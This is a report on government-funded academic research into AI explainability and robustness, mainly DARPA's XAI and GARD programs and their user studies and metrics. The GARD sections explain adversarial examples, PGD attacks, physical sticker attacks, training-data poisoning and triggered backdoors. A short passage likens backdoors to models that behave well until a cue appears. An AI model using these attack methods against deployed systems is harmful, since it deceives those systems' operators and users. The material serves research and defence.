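# Defense and government funding programs behind academic research on AI robustness and explainability

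## How government agencies turn a need into university research

Since the mid-2010s, government agencies in the United States and Europe have paid university researchers to work on the reliability of AI systems. The work includes explaining why a system gave a particular answer, stopping people from fooling it, finding behavior that someone has hidden inside it, and showing that a machine with learned parts is safe enough to use. Several of the best-known programs came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research with military uses through fixed-term programs with stated goals. IARPA follows the same model for the US intelligence community. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university science in general, and the European Union also has a large research budget.

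The US government set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. DARPA has no laboratories, and its program managers, who number about 100, spend its budget ($3.5 billion in fiscal 2021) mostly on work by companies. Universities and colleges did an estimated 18% of its research and development in fiscal 2020, worth $668 million, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

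### The research problems

Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why an AI system produced an output. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing for prospective applicants, used the case of an analyst searching a huge collection of videos and other data. The system recommends certain items. The analyst has to decide which ones to pursue and which are false alarms, and can do that better knowing why the system picked them. (Interpretability usually means the study of what happens inside the model to cause its behavior, though some researchers use the two words interchangeably.)

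An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, described an attacker who knows the algorithm and designs a sticker that makes an image classifier label a tank as a school bus. DARPA's call for research on the problem, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), pointed out that the right pattern of pixels might almost never occur by chance, but an attacker can produce it every time. Ordinary testing is therefore a poor guide to this kind of failure.

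An attacker can act earlier by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears in a model only when a trigger is present. Suppose someone slips a few hundred photographs into a training set, all showing stop signs with a small yellow square and labeled as speed-limit signs. The finished model reads normal stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it misreads any stop sign that has a yellow square.

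A learning-enabled component is one part of a larger machine, and its behavior comes from data. For example, in an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, a neural network estimates from the camera image how far the aircraft is from the center line, and conventional code turns the wheels. Engineers can check the conventional code against a written specification, but nobody wrote the network's rule, and there is no obvious specification for what a center line looks like.

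These problems all belong to AI safety in the broad sense, because each can lead a system to do damage its builders did not intend. They differ from alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users want it to pursue. In the tank example, the goal of naming the vehicle is not in doubt, but an outsider has made the classifier fail at it. A perfect defense against stickers would not stop an AI agent from competently pursuing the wrong goal. DARPA drew a similar line in the GARD call, which excluded agent models, game theory and AI strategy as problems for other programs.

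Defense research and alignment research overlap most clearly on backdoors. A model that behaves well until some cue appears is hard to catch for much the same reasons whether an attacker planted the behavior or training produced it by accident. The two fields overlap less on explanations. Gunning wanted explanations to help a user decide when to rely on a system. Someone worried about alignment also has to ask whether the system's explanation of its behavior is true, which is harder to settle with a user study.

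### One program from idea to handover

GARD, the program on adversarial examples, is a good one to follow because the paperwork from both ends is public.

A DARPA program starts with a program manager, who typically comes from a university, a company or another part of government and stays for three to five years. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016) says the agency's research topics come mainly from these managers, and quotes office director John Launchbury: "Nothing happens unless a program manager is passionate about it." That is slightly too strong for the agency as a whole. In *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, Windham described its decision-making as mostly bottom-up, with the director and deputy director naming broad areas that matter to the Pentagon.

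At this stage, the manager mostly explores the field. In *Program Management at DARPA*, Larry Jackel recalled arriving with a general brief to apply machine learning to robots but no direct experience of robotics. Jackel spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, worked out what was limiting the robots, and proposed three programs to fix it. Office directors coached Jackel through the pitch, and the agency's director made the decision.

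Hava Siegelmann was the program manager for GARD, and the call includes the survey of the field that justified the program. Researchers had already published dozens of attacks and defenses. Most defenses worked only against the specific attack they were designed for, and others soon found ways around them. The most promising approach, training a model on altered inputs, was slow and protected only against small changes of one predetermined kind. The stated need was therefore for defenses that hold against whole classes of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and a better way of testing.

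The call then turns that need into a work plan. DARPA divided GARD into two technical areas, one for theory and defenses, with several funded teams, and one for building a testbed, with a single team. No organization could win work in both, so nobody would help to grade their own defense. The plan ran for 48 months in three phases, starting with single sensors, then several sensors together, then mixtures such as sound and video. Each phase had numerical targets. The main measure was the share of lost accuracy that a defense won back:

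(M − P) / (N − P)

Here N is the model's accuracy with no attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. DARPA's targets for images were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 in successive phases. For a model that is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack, a defense would have to raise accuracy under attack above 34%, then 66%, then 86%.

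A number like this is reliable only if the attack used to produce it is strong. DARPA warned in the call that teams could game a related measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. This may be partly why a separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios and ran the main tests near the end of each phase.

DARPA posted the call on February 12, 2019. Applicants had two weeks to submit an optional five-page abstract and about two months to write a full proposal. Jackel, writing about earlier programs, remembered reading perhaps a hundred proposals and said that DARPA typically received five to ten times as many as it could fund. A handful of government employees under the program manager ranked the proposals, and the director's office went down the list until the money ran out. The Congressional Research Service noted that program managers can ask outside scientists for reviews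 but do not have to. It also reported a complaint that, because current and former managers identify new ones, the same network of researchers may keep supplying both the people and the ideas.

The manager stays involved after the work starts. GARD's teams had to hold a monthly call or meeting with DARPA, submit a written report every quarter and attend two review meetings a year. Jackel, who gave teams technical advice and helped plan the tests, thought programs very rarely went as their managers expected. A manager who sees no progress toward the milestones can end a team's work early, and DARPA considers this willingness to stop work one of its strengths.

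The last step is transition, the handover of results to someone who will use them. In March 2024 Turek said that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the military, and that DARPA had also released open-source tools to researchers. He described tools that the military could customize for its own needs, which is an earlier stage than use in a fielded system. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, DefenseScoop reported.

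### Why universities can usually publish

A defense agency can pay for research on fooling AI systems and let anyone read the results. The rule allowing this goes back to a 1985 presidential directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189), issued amid concern that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that a good deal of technology was leaking, but little of it through universities and open science.

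The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Those results are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If an agency thinks national security requires control, it must classify the research, and it must consider whether to classify it before making the award. It cannot restrict unclassified research unless a statute provides for the restrictions.

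In the GARD call, DARPA said it expected fundamental research to meet the program's goals and did not plan to restrict publication. It kept the right to require prior approval where results were likely to reveal the performance of military systems. Such results were unlikely because GARD excluded attacks on military systems and work on military datasets, and its teams could use only attacks that were already in the literature. Universities can therefore publish freely on a general version of the problem, but someone else has to test whether their results hold for the Pentagon's own sensors.

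Defense agencies have sometimes departed from the Department of Defense's policy of open publication. A 2008 survey by the university association AAU and the Council on Governmental Relations found that these agencies and their contractors were adding clauses that improperly limited publication and the participation of foreign researchers. The department reaffirmed its policy that June, partly because of the survey. In a memo on the subject, the department tells its agencies that exceptions to the open conduct of such research should be "extremely rare" and need high-level approval.

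More recent restrictions concern who does the research. In January 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, announced annual spot checks of awards and a shared database of risk reviews (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). New review rules followed in March. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), a university may not use the department's money for fundamental research with an organization on any of 13 federal lists, up from four the previous year, and even a co-author at a listed institution can trigger extra conditions. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF has announced it will move its own rules closer to the department's. These rules constrain machine learning research because the field is so international, though the finished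 papers are still public.

### NSF and the European Union

At NSF, the researcher usually comes up with the idea. NSF publishes solicitations on particular themes, but applicants define the project. Outside scientists then judge the proposal on intellectual merit (whether it would advance knowledge) and broader impacts (whether it would benefit society). A program officer weighs the reviews and makes a recommendation to a division director, as NSF's *Merit Review* describes. NSF's officers generally inherit their programs and rely heavily on the reviewers' rankings. They do not usually set quarterly targets or redesign the work halfway through.

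A DARPA manager needs only their own judgment and a director's approval to put a dozen teams on a problem that the field has neglected. NSF is more likely to fund what other specialists already think is worth doing. That protects against one official's bad idea, but it can also make it harder to get funding for a good idea that few specialists share yet.

The contrast has become less sharp. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that in December 2025 NSF cut the minimum for most proposals from three external reviews to two reviews, only one of which has to be external in some cases. In a memo to staff, NSF blamed a 43-day government shutdown, the resulting backlog and a much smaller workforce. NSF has also announced that its oversight board wants the awards as a whole to follow national priorities, including national security, more closely. However, NSF plans fewer but broader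 solicitations, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. This change works in the opposite direction, because broader solicitations leave applicants more room to choose.

The European Union mixes the two models. For most of its collaborative research, the European Commission writes multi-year work programs whose topics follow from policy: a new law, an industrial strategy, a climate target. Each topic describes the outcomes that the Commission wants. Groups of universities, companies and institutes from several countries then apply together, and independent experts score the proposals. The choice of subject is therefore political and the choice of team looks more like peer review. (The European Research Council is the main exception. It funds researchers' own ideas.)

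### How a funder can change a field

Funders can affect what a field does by choosing topics, adding people and resources, supporting shared tests and datasets, and paying to train students.

An agency's choice of topics matters most when no one else would fund the research. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA justified its newest program in this area by arguing that many AI problems important to national security get little attention because they have no immediate commercial use.

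In 2016, Gunning told applicants to the Explainable AI program to expect 8 to 12 main teams, each receiving $800,000 to $2 million a year, for a total of about $6 million to $24 million a year. Gunning also required each team to include both a machine-learning group and a group that studies how people use computers. Such a requirement can change which researchers work together, regardless of what they discover.

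Shared tests are less glamorous but may last longer. GARD's researchers built a public testbed called Armory, along with a toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists all of them for anyone to use. Professors get little credit for maintaining such software, so it makes sense for a program to pay for it. A four-year program also lasts about as long as a doctorate, so a student who joins at the start can write a whole thesis on the sponsor's problem, then keep working on the subject at a company or a new laboratory after the program ends.

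None of these channels shows how much a program achieved. That depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the program and what would have happened without it. Suppose a professor publishes a new defense in 2022 on a DARPA contract. If NSF would otherwise have funded the same project and the paper would have come out in 2023, DARPA's money made the defense available a year earlier. If the professor would otherwise have worked on medical images and nobody else would have had the idea, the defense exists only because of DARPA's money. The published paper looks identical in both cases. DARPA was already describing attacks on machine learning as a rapidly growing field when it issued the call for GARD in 2019, so a later rise in the number of papers is weak evidence that the program caused it.

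## DARPA's Explainable AI program and its user studies

DARPA planned its Explainable AI program, known as XAI, with two users in mind. One was an analyst with too many videos to review, and the other was an operator trying out a new autonomous system, such as a drone, who has to decide which missions to give it. Neither built the system or is likely to know much about neural networks. In the 2016 call for the program, Gunning argued that both would still need to understand the reasons for the system's decisions to use it well.

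The program focused on end users rather than the engineers who develop the models. In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for applicants, DARPA described the user as an expert in the subject at hand but not in AI. An engineer looking for a fault may want a chart of what each layer of a network computes, while an analyst wants to know whether a particular alarm is worth investigating. DARPA told applicants that the model and the interface would count equally. It also said that an explanation had to give an understandable rationale but did not have to convince the user that the system was right.

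*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) described the goal as "appropriate" trust, meaning that people rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. If an explanation makes people more confident in every answer, they will also accept more of the system's mistakes.

DARPA kept the program unclassified and let teams start with test problems unrelated to defense, so much of the evidence comes from video games, driving footage and ordinary photographs.

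### The teams and their tasks

The program had three technical areas. In the largest, 11 teams built systems that explain themselves, each with a model and an interface. In the second, a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition worked on the psychology of explanation. The third was evaluation, which DARPA gave to the Naval Research Laboratory. (The 2016 call lists only the first two, because DARPA did not want outside bids for the evaluation.)

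Universities led seven of the 11 method teams. Each team chose one or both of two test areas. Data analytics, based on the analyst's problem, used video, images or text. Autonomy, based on the operator's, mostly used simulated vehicles and games. Gunning and Aha described the teams' plans after the first year:

| Lead organization | Approach | Test area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks that describe or show what influenced them | Both |
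| Charles River Analytics | Causal models of a trained system, presented as narratives | Both |
| UCLA | Graphs of scenes and tasks that a user can ask about | Both |
| Oregon State | Game-playing agents whose decisions a tester can inspect | Autonomy |
| PARC | A shared vocabulary for an operator and a simulated drone | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explanations of an agent's choices and the training data behind them | Autonomy |
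| SRI International | Answers about images and films, with visual evidence | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Networks with neurons labeled by concept | Analytics |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that users can correct | Analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep networks | Analytics |
| Rutgers | A few well-chosen examples that convey what a model has learned | Analytics |

The evaluators wanted to measure whether users liked the explanation, had an accurate mental model (their own picture of how the system works), did their task better, and trusted the system at the right times. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a user can find it clear and satisfying but still misunderstand the system.

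Gunning and Aha listed four conditions for the experiments. In three, people would use the new system with full, partial or no explanations. In the fourth, they would use the best ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The fourth condition matters because an explainable system might be less accurate. Without it, a team could show that explanations helped people use its own system, even if the same people would have done better with a more accurate system and no explanations.

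### Three ways to produce an explanation

Gunning sketched three approaches in the call, and DARPA funded all of them.

Deep explanation means modifying or adding to a deep neural network so that it produces explanations along with its answers. Raytheon BBN's team, which included researchers from MIT, applied this to a system that answers questions about images. The team matched individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, to concepts people can name. One neuron might respond mainly to wheels and another to handlebars. When the network identifies a bicycle, the system turns the labels of the active neurons into a sentence, such as "This is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars." It can also highlight the parts of the picture that affected those neurons most, show similar cases from the training data, and explain why it rejected other answers. If a label is inaccurate,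 for example because the "wheel" neuron also responds to dinner plates, the user gets a fluent but wrong explanation.

With interpretable models, researchers start from a type of model that people can follow. UCLA's team represented a scene as a parse graph, a branching diagram like the ones linguists draw for sentences. If several cameras film two people unloading a truck, the graph has the whole event at the top and the people, truck and boxes below it, with links for the order of events and for what caused what. When a user asks why the system labeled the event as unloading, a second component infers what the user wants to know and finds the relevant branch. It can show how the parts add up to the event, what would have happened if someone had acted differently, or why the system preferred one course of action. The system is still partly opaque because deep networks supply the visual features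 at the bottom of the graph.

Model induction builds a second, simpler model of the original model's behavior by running experiments on the original without changing it. Researchers had published methods of this kind before the program began. Charles River Analytics tried it on a network that detects pedestrians. The software first finds how the network represents concepts that a user has chosen. It then includes or removes each concept and records how the output changes. For example, if the detector is 90% confident when a person's legs are visible and 40% confident when they are not, the legs add 50 percentage points in that picture. The software builds a causal model from many such trials and gives the user a short narrative of which concepts mattered and how they interacted.

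Charles River's software looked inside the network, whereas the purest versions of model induction use only inputs and outputs. With either approach, the user learns about the second model rather than the original. The two may differ in exactly the unusual cases where the original goes wrong, which are the ones the analyst most needs to know about.

### Plans that DARPA dropped

In the original plan, every team would face common test problems in the second phase. Gunning asked applicants to consider problems that could grow into an open international competition. This did not happen. In a retrospective on the program, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote that it quickly became clear that exploring a variety of approaches in many settings would be more valuable.

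There was a reasonable case for not testing the 11 XAI systems on a common task. A drone operator and an intelligence analyst need different explanations, and it would have been hard to find a task that was fair to such different systems. But without one, nobody can rank the XAI teams or say which of the three approaches works best. In GARD, by contrast, DARPA could compare two defenses by the share of lost accuracy that each recovered.

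The Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators, led by Eric Vorm, developed an explanation scoring system that, despite its name, mostly graded the user studies. It covered each study's task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis, along with the explanations and the interface, and produced a numerical score for how sound the design was. A team that ran a good experiment could score highly even if its explanations had not helped anyone.

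DARPA had asked the psychology team to summarize existing theories and then, within 24 months, to deliver a computational model of explanation, meaning software that predicts how well an explanation will work. The team was supposed to check those predictions against the other teams' results. Gunning and colleagues admitted that this was "a bridge too far." Without such a model, developers cannot screen out bad explanations before recruiting participants, so each new kind of explanation needs its own experiment.

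The psychology team produced a descriptive model, which the evaluators used to decide what to measure. In this model, an explanation improves the user's mental model, which improves performance and leads to appropriate trust. Researchers at the psychology team's institutions later found the model too simple. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) calls an early version a "spoon feeding" model because it leaves out the user's effort to make sense of the system.

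The same paper presents a seven-level scale based on talks with the XAI teams. At the lowest level, the system shows which parts of the input it used, for example with a heat map over a photograph. The next levels show examples of its successes and failures, then its decision rules, then the reasons for its mistakes. Near the top, users can change the input and see what happens, and at the highest level they can also correct the system. The researchers applied the scale to recent literature and found that many systems were still near the bottom.

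### Oregon State's strategy game

The funded teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people, according to the retrospective. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked through a study alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most of the participants probably had much less expertise than the users DARPA had in mind.

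*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the most informative experiments, though a fairly small one. The researchers built a simple strategy game at Oregon State University in which an AI agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each turn, the agent must attack something in one of the quadrants. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. The agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and adjusted to the rewards that followed.

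An agent like this normally computes one number for each action, its expected future score. The number shows which action the agent prefers but not why. The researchers therefore had the agent learn a separate prediction for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and add them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and c is the type of reward. Suppose attacking a fort has a total predicted reward of 90, made up of +120 for destroying an enemy and −30 for expected damage to friends, while attacking a tank has a total of 60. The user can see that the agent accepts some risk to its friends for a bigger gain. The interface showed these predictions as bars.

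The second kind of explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect the model's prediction. The software changed one property of an object at a time, for instance by removing a tank or altering an object's health by 30%. The objects whose changes most affected the prediction appeared brightest.

The researchers recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They randomly assigned each session to one of four conditions: reward bars, saliency maps, both, or no explanation. Participants watched the agent make 14 decisions over two hours. Before each decision, they predicted what the agent would attack, and afterward they saw its choice along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

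People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = .005, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 1 of 200 experiments). Reward bars had a clear effect across the groups (p = .012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (p = .086).

The reward bars also helped some people find a flaw in the agent. It had learned partly from its own random moves, some of which hit its friends. It kept predicting penalties for this even after training, when it no longer made random moves. Eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

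The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. 77% of participants failed to predict that the agent would pass up a chance to save a friend and attack an enemy elsewhere. At two other decisions, every group did worse than random guessing among the four quadrants. In three cases, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. One participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy in the weakest health, while people with all the bars and maps tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

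For DARPA's purposes, the predictions matter more than the descriptions. An operator who can explain well how a drone decides, but can't predict what it will do next, still doesn't know when to rely on it. The experiment had limits, since the participants were students, mostly with gaming experience, and the game was much simpler than a military mission. But a more complicated system seems unlikely to be easier to predict.

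In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues described the group's next attempt. They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no explicit model of its game, so they built an agent with one for a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The new agent looked ahead through possible moves, and users could explore the resulting tree. The study compared two groups of 11 people. Those who used the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while those who saw an agent without such a model made 20.

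The group then adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army developed in the 1970s in which soldiers go over what should have happened, what did happen and why. The researchers had users review the agent's decisions in the same way, predicting each one before they saw it. In an experiment on finding flaws in the agent's reasoning, people who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for people who didn't. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

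Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference came from giving one group a way to work through them. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an AI's explanations is a learning activity, and that researchers should treat explaining as a kind of teaching. An agency that wants its operators to judge a system well might therefore benefit more from giving them structured training than from adding another chart to the screen.

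### Berkeley's advice-taking car

UC Berkeley's team worked on self-driving cars. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a system to control a vehicle and explain its actions in words, for example that the car was moving forward because its lane was clear. The system is included in XAITK, the program's public toolkit, a website that collects the teams' code, papers and lessons. According to XAITK's *Explainable AI self-driving controller*, the models need human-written descriptions and explanations to learn from. Reusing the method on drone footage, for example, would require paying people to write new ones.

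Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, built a self-driving system that people can advise. One part of the system generates a written observation about the road, such as "the road is wet." Another turns the observation into a command, such as "slow down," and a controller then calculates the path and speed. People can supply rules during training, or an observation or a command while the system is driving.

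The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator. The car failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking. When they told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign," it failed less often. Twenty judges rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5 after seeing it drive without explanations, with explanations, or with explanations before and after advice. Explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the car take advice raised it significantly more.

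In the retrospective, Gunning and colleagues called Berkeley's finding that advice improves trust beyond what explanations achieve "intriguing." They expected users to prefer systems they could correct quickly. That seems likely, but this experiment is weak evidence that people trusted the car appropriately, because the judges rated how much they trusted it and nobody tested whether they could tell when it would fail. The car had missed a red light and did better when a human told it the light was red, so a passenger might reasonably conclude that it needs close supervision in the rain.

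The Rutgers team came closer to measuring the right thing, which is whether explanations help people judge which predictions to trust. It chose small sets of example images to convey what a classifier had learned, and Gunning and Aha reported that these helped people make that judgment when the kinds of images were familiar.

### Accuracy and explainability

Gunning planned the program around what the call describes as an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, were easy to follow but less accurate. Gunning and Aha drew this as a graph with the methods spread along a slope. They labeled the graph "notional," so it shows an expected pattern rather than measurements.

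Not everyone accepted that people had to choose between accuracy and interpretability. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that researchers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her advice is much easier to follow if interpretable models lose little accuracy. The loss is likely to differ between a table of medical records, where each column already has a meaning, and a photograph, where a single pixel means almost nothing.

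By 2021, Gunning and colleagues had moderated their view, reporting evidence that explainability can improve performance. They offered a plausible reason: training a system to explain its answers gives it extra feedback, which may lead it to learn more useful features. They added that this may not hold in every case.

The results from the Berkeley car give some support. Kim and colleagues had each model predict six positions over the next three seconds and measured how far these were, on average, from the human driver's path. A model that took simple commands, such as to turn or to follow the lane, had a median error of 1.35 meters. Adding the written observations and actions cut this to 0.81 meters, and a better visual component cut it to 0.65. These models also received the car's current speed as an input. Without it, the gains were much smaller, with the median error falling from 2.28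 meters to 2.14 and then 1.93.

The driving model that gave explanations drove more like a human than the simpler model did. It had also learned from notes that people wrote for the training videos, describing what the driver was doing and why, while the simpler model had not. The result supports the managers' claim that explanation can go along with better performance, at least for this task. It is less clear whether explaining caused the improvement, because the same notes might have helped just as much in a model that never showed the user an explanation.

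### Influence on the field

Gunning and colleagues also wrote that the program "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research on explainable AI, including research that DARPA did not fund. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* likewise calls the program "a major impetus for the field." But its authors work at institutions that were on the funded psychology team, and they also note that the idea of explainable AI is older than the program. The field had other reasons to grow, such as the spread of deep learning and legal demands for explanations in Europe. Four years of funding for 11 teams very likely had some effect, but neither source shows how large it was.

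The managers of DARPA's Explainable AI program thought one of its main lessons was the need for carefully designed user studies, which they called the gold standard for assessing explanations. If the program shaped the field, other researchers should have started testing their explanations on people.

Few papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on the subject. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases suggesting a test with people, such as "user interview," and found 253 papers. After reading these, they concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested a method on people. Suh had expected about 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work.

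The true figure is almost certainly higher. The search terms did not include "user study," which is how Anderson and colleagues describe their experiment in the first sentence of their abstract. Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 papers by hand, so they would have missed any study that an abstract described in other words. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five tested a method with users. That share is probably a better guide. Suh and colleagues say that even if their own count is ten times too low, only 7% of papers include such a test.

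The studies also had quality problems. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and others simply asked participants whether the output was explainable, or compared the output with an obviously bad alternative.

Some researchers skip user studies because they say their models are explainable by design. Others object that people are biased and that a representative group is hard to recruit. Suh and colleagues answer that standard machine learning datasets have the same faults, and researchers use them anyway. They also point to earlier work in which experts were far too confident that they understood methods they had helped create. They accept one exception, for models that scientists use to discover how something in nature works, because other experts can check the discovery directly.

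These numbers are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the catalyst claim. DARPA-funded teams ran user studies because their contracts required it, but most researchers skip them, and there is little sign that the practice spread. User studies are slow and need ethics approval, and computer scientists can usually publish without them. The count covers about a decade as a whole, so it could hide some improvement since 2021.

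### Network dissection and later interpretability research

In 2015, when DARPA was planning the program, the press was full of speculation about superintelligence. Gunning and colleagues wrote in the retrospective that by 2021 the "AI apocalypse" had faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity." That assessment has become outdated. ChatGPT came out about a year later, and many researchers now look inside models to find out whether a capable system has learned goals that nobody intended, a concern these managers had set aside.

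The part of the program closest to that work is network dissection, a systematic way of labeling neurons as Raytheon BBN's system did. Researchers start with a large collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as wheels or sky. They run the images through a network and record where a particular neuron responds most strongly. Then they compare that area, A, with the area people marked for a concept, B:

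overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is the area shared by a neuron's response and an object, divided by the total area the two cover. If a neuron responds to 100 pixels, the wheels take up 120, and 80 are in both, the score is 80/140, or 0.57. A neuron that scores well for wheels across many images gets the label "wheel." In a related method for networks that generate images, researchers switch off a group of neurons and see what disappears from the picture. This is stronger evidence because it tests whether the neurons affect the output.

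Current interpretability researchers still ask which part of a network represents which concept, and what changing that part does. They have largely moved from studying single neurons to studying patterns across many neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They also study language models, where they can't label a concept like honesty by marking pixels.

Gunning and Aha trace Raytheon BBN's labeled neurons to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which predates the program. Zhou and colleagues presented it in May 2015, 15 months before DARPA posted its call. The program did support later work, as the retrospective lists network dissection and the version for image generators among the techniques its teams explored.

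It is harder to say how much of that later work depended on DARPA, because university groups often combine several sources of money. In their paper on the advice-taking car, for example, Kim and colleagues thank the XAI program, the research center Berkeley DeepDrive and a Samsung scholarship. Research on network dissection was already producing results when DARPA began to fund it, and the agency helped pay for the next few years of work. DARPA returned to research on the internal workings of models in 2026 with AI Forge, this time with NSF as a partner.

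## DARPA's GARD program and defenses against deceptive inputs

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019, while its Explainable AI teams were still at work. Those teams were mostly helping people cope with model errors that occur without outside interference, whereas GARD addressed errors that someone causes deliberately. The announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gave the example of an altered stop sign that any human driver could still read but that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

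Hava Siegelmann, GARD's program manager, said in the announcement, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." Siegelmann left shortly before the work started, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision professor, took over. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said he did not think any one defense could stay perfect forever. Nobody had found a complete solution in ordinary cybersecurity, and he didn't expect one for AI.

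### Small changes to every pixel

When GARD began, most researchers were studying attackers who can change every pixel in a picture, but only slightly. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

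Here L is the loss, θ is the model's learned parameters, x is the picture, y is the correct label and δ is the change to the picture. The limit ε keeps the change small. Researchers often set it to 8/255, which lets each color value move by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate whether brightening or darkening a given pixel would raise the loss. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats this many times.

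Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same attack to train better models. Their version of adversarial training solves this problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the most harmful allowed change to each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the model so that it classifies the altered picture correctly. In principle, the finished model resists every attack that stays within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. This depends on PGD finding changes that are close to the worst possible. To check, the researchers started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The changes it found were almost equally harmful, with no outliers.

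One model correctly classified 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, under the strongest attacks its developers tried. An ordinary model gets about 0% under such attacks.

DARPA made adversarial training the baseline that GARD's teams had to beat. It is slow because it requires running a whole attack for every training picture. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which GARD helped to fund, shows how narrow its protection is. A model trained against small changes to every pixel was right 56% of the time under that attack, but only 5% of the time when the attacker slightly warped the shapes in the picture instead.

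### More realistic attackers

A sticker on a stop sign doesn't fit the formula because it changes a small part of the picture completely and leaves the rest alone. The attacker also never touches the image file, so a defense that looks for tampering with the file won't detect the attack. DARPA planned at least one test with physical objects in each phase of the program.

The agency also wanted defenses for sound and video, where there was much less earlier research. Every team working on practical defenses had to cover still images and at least one of the two. Teams could also work on poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. (IARPA ran a separate program, TrojAI, on finding backdoors in finished models.)

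DARPA asked for a clear threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including all its learned values. A black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker can't do either, so they have to build the attack on a similar model and hope it works on the real one. These distinctions matter because some defenses work only by hiding the model or making harmful changes hard to calculate from it, and a blind attacker gets around them by using a different model.

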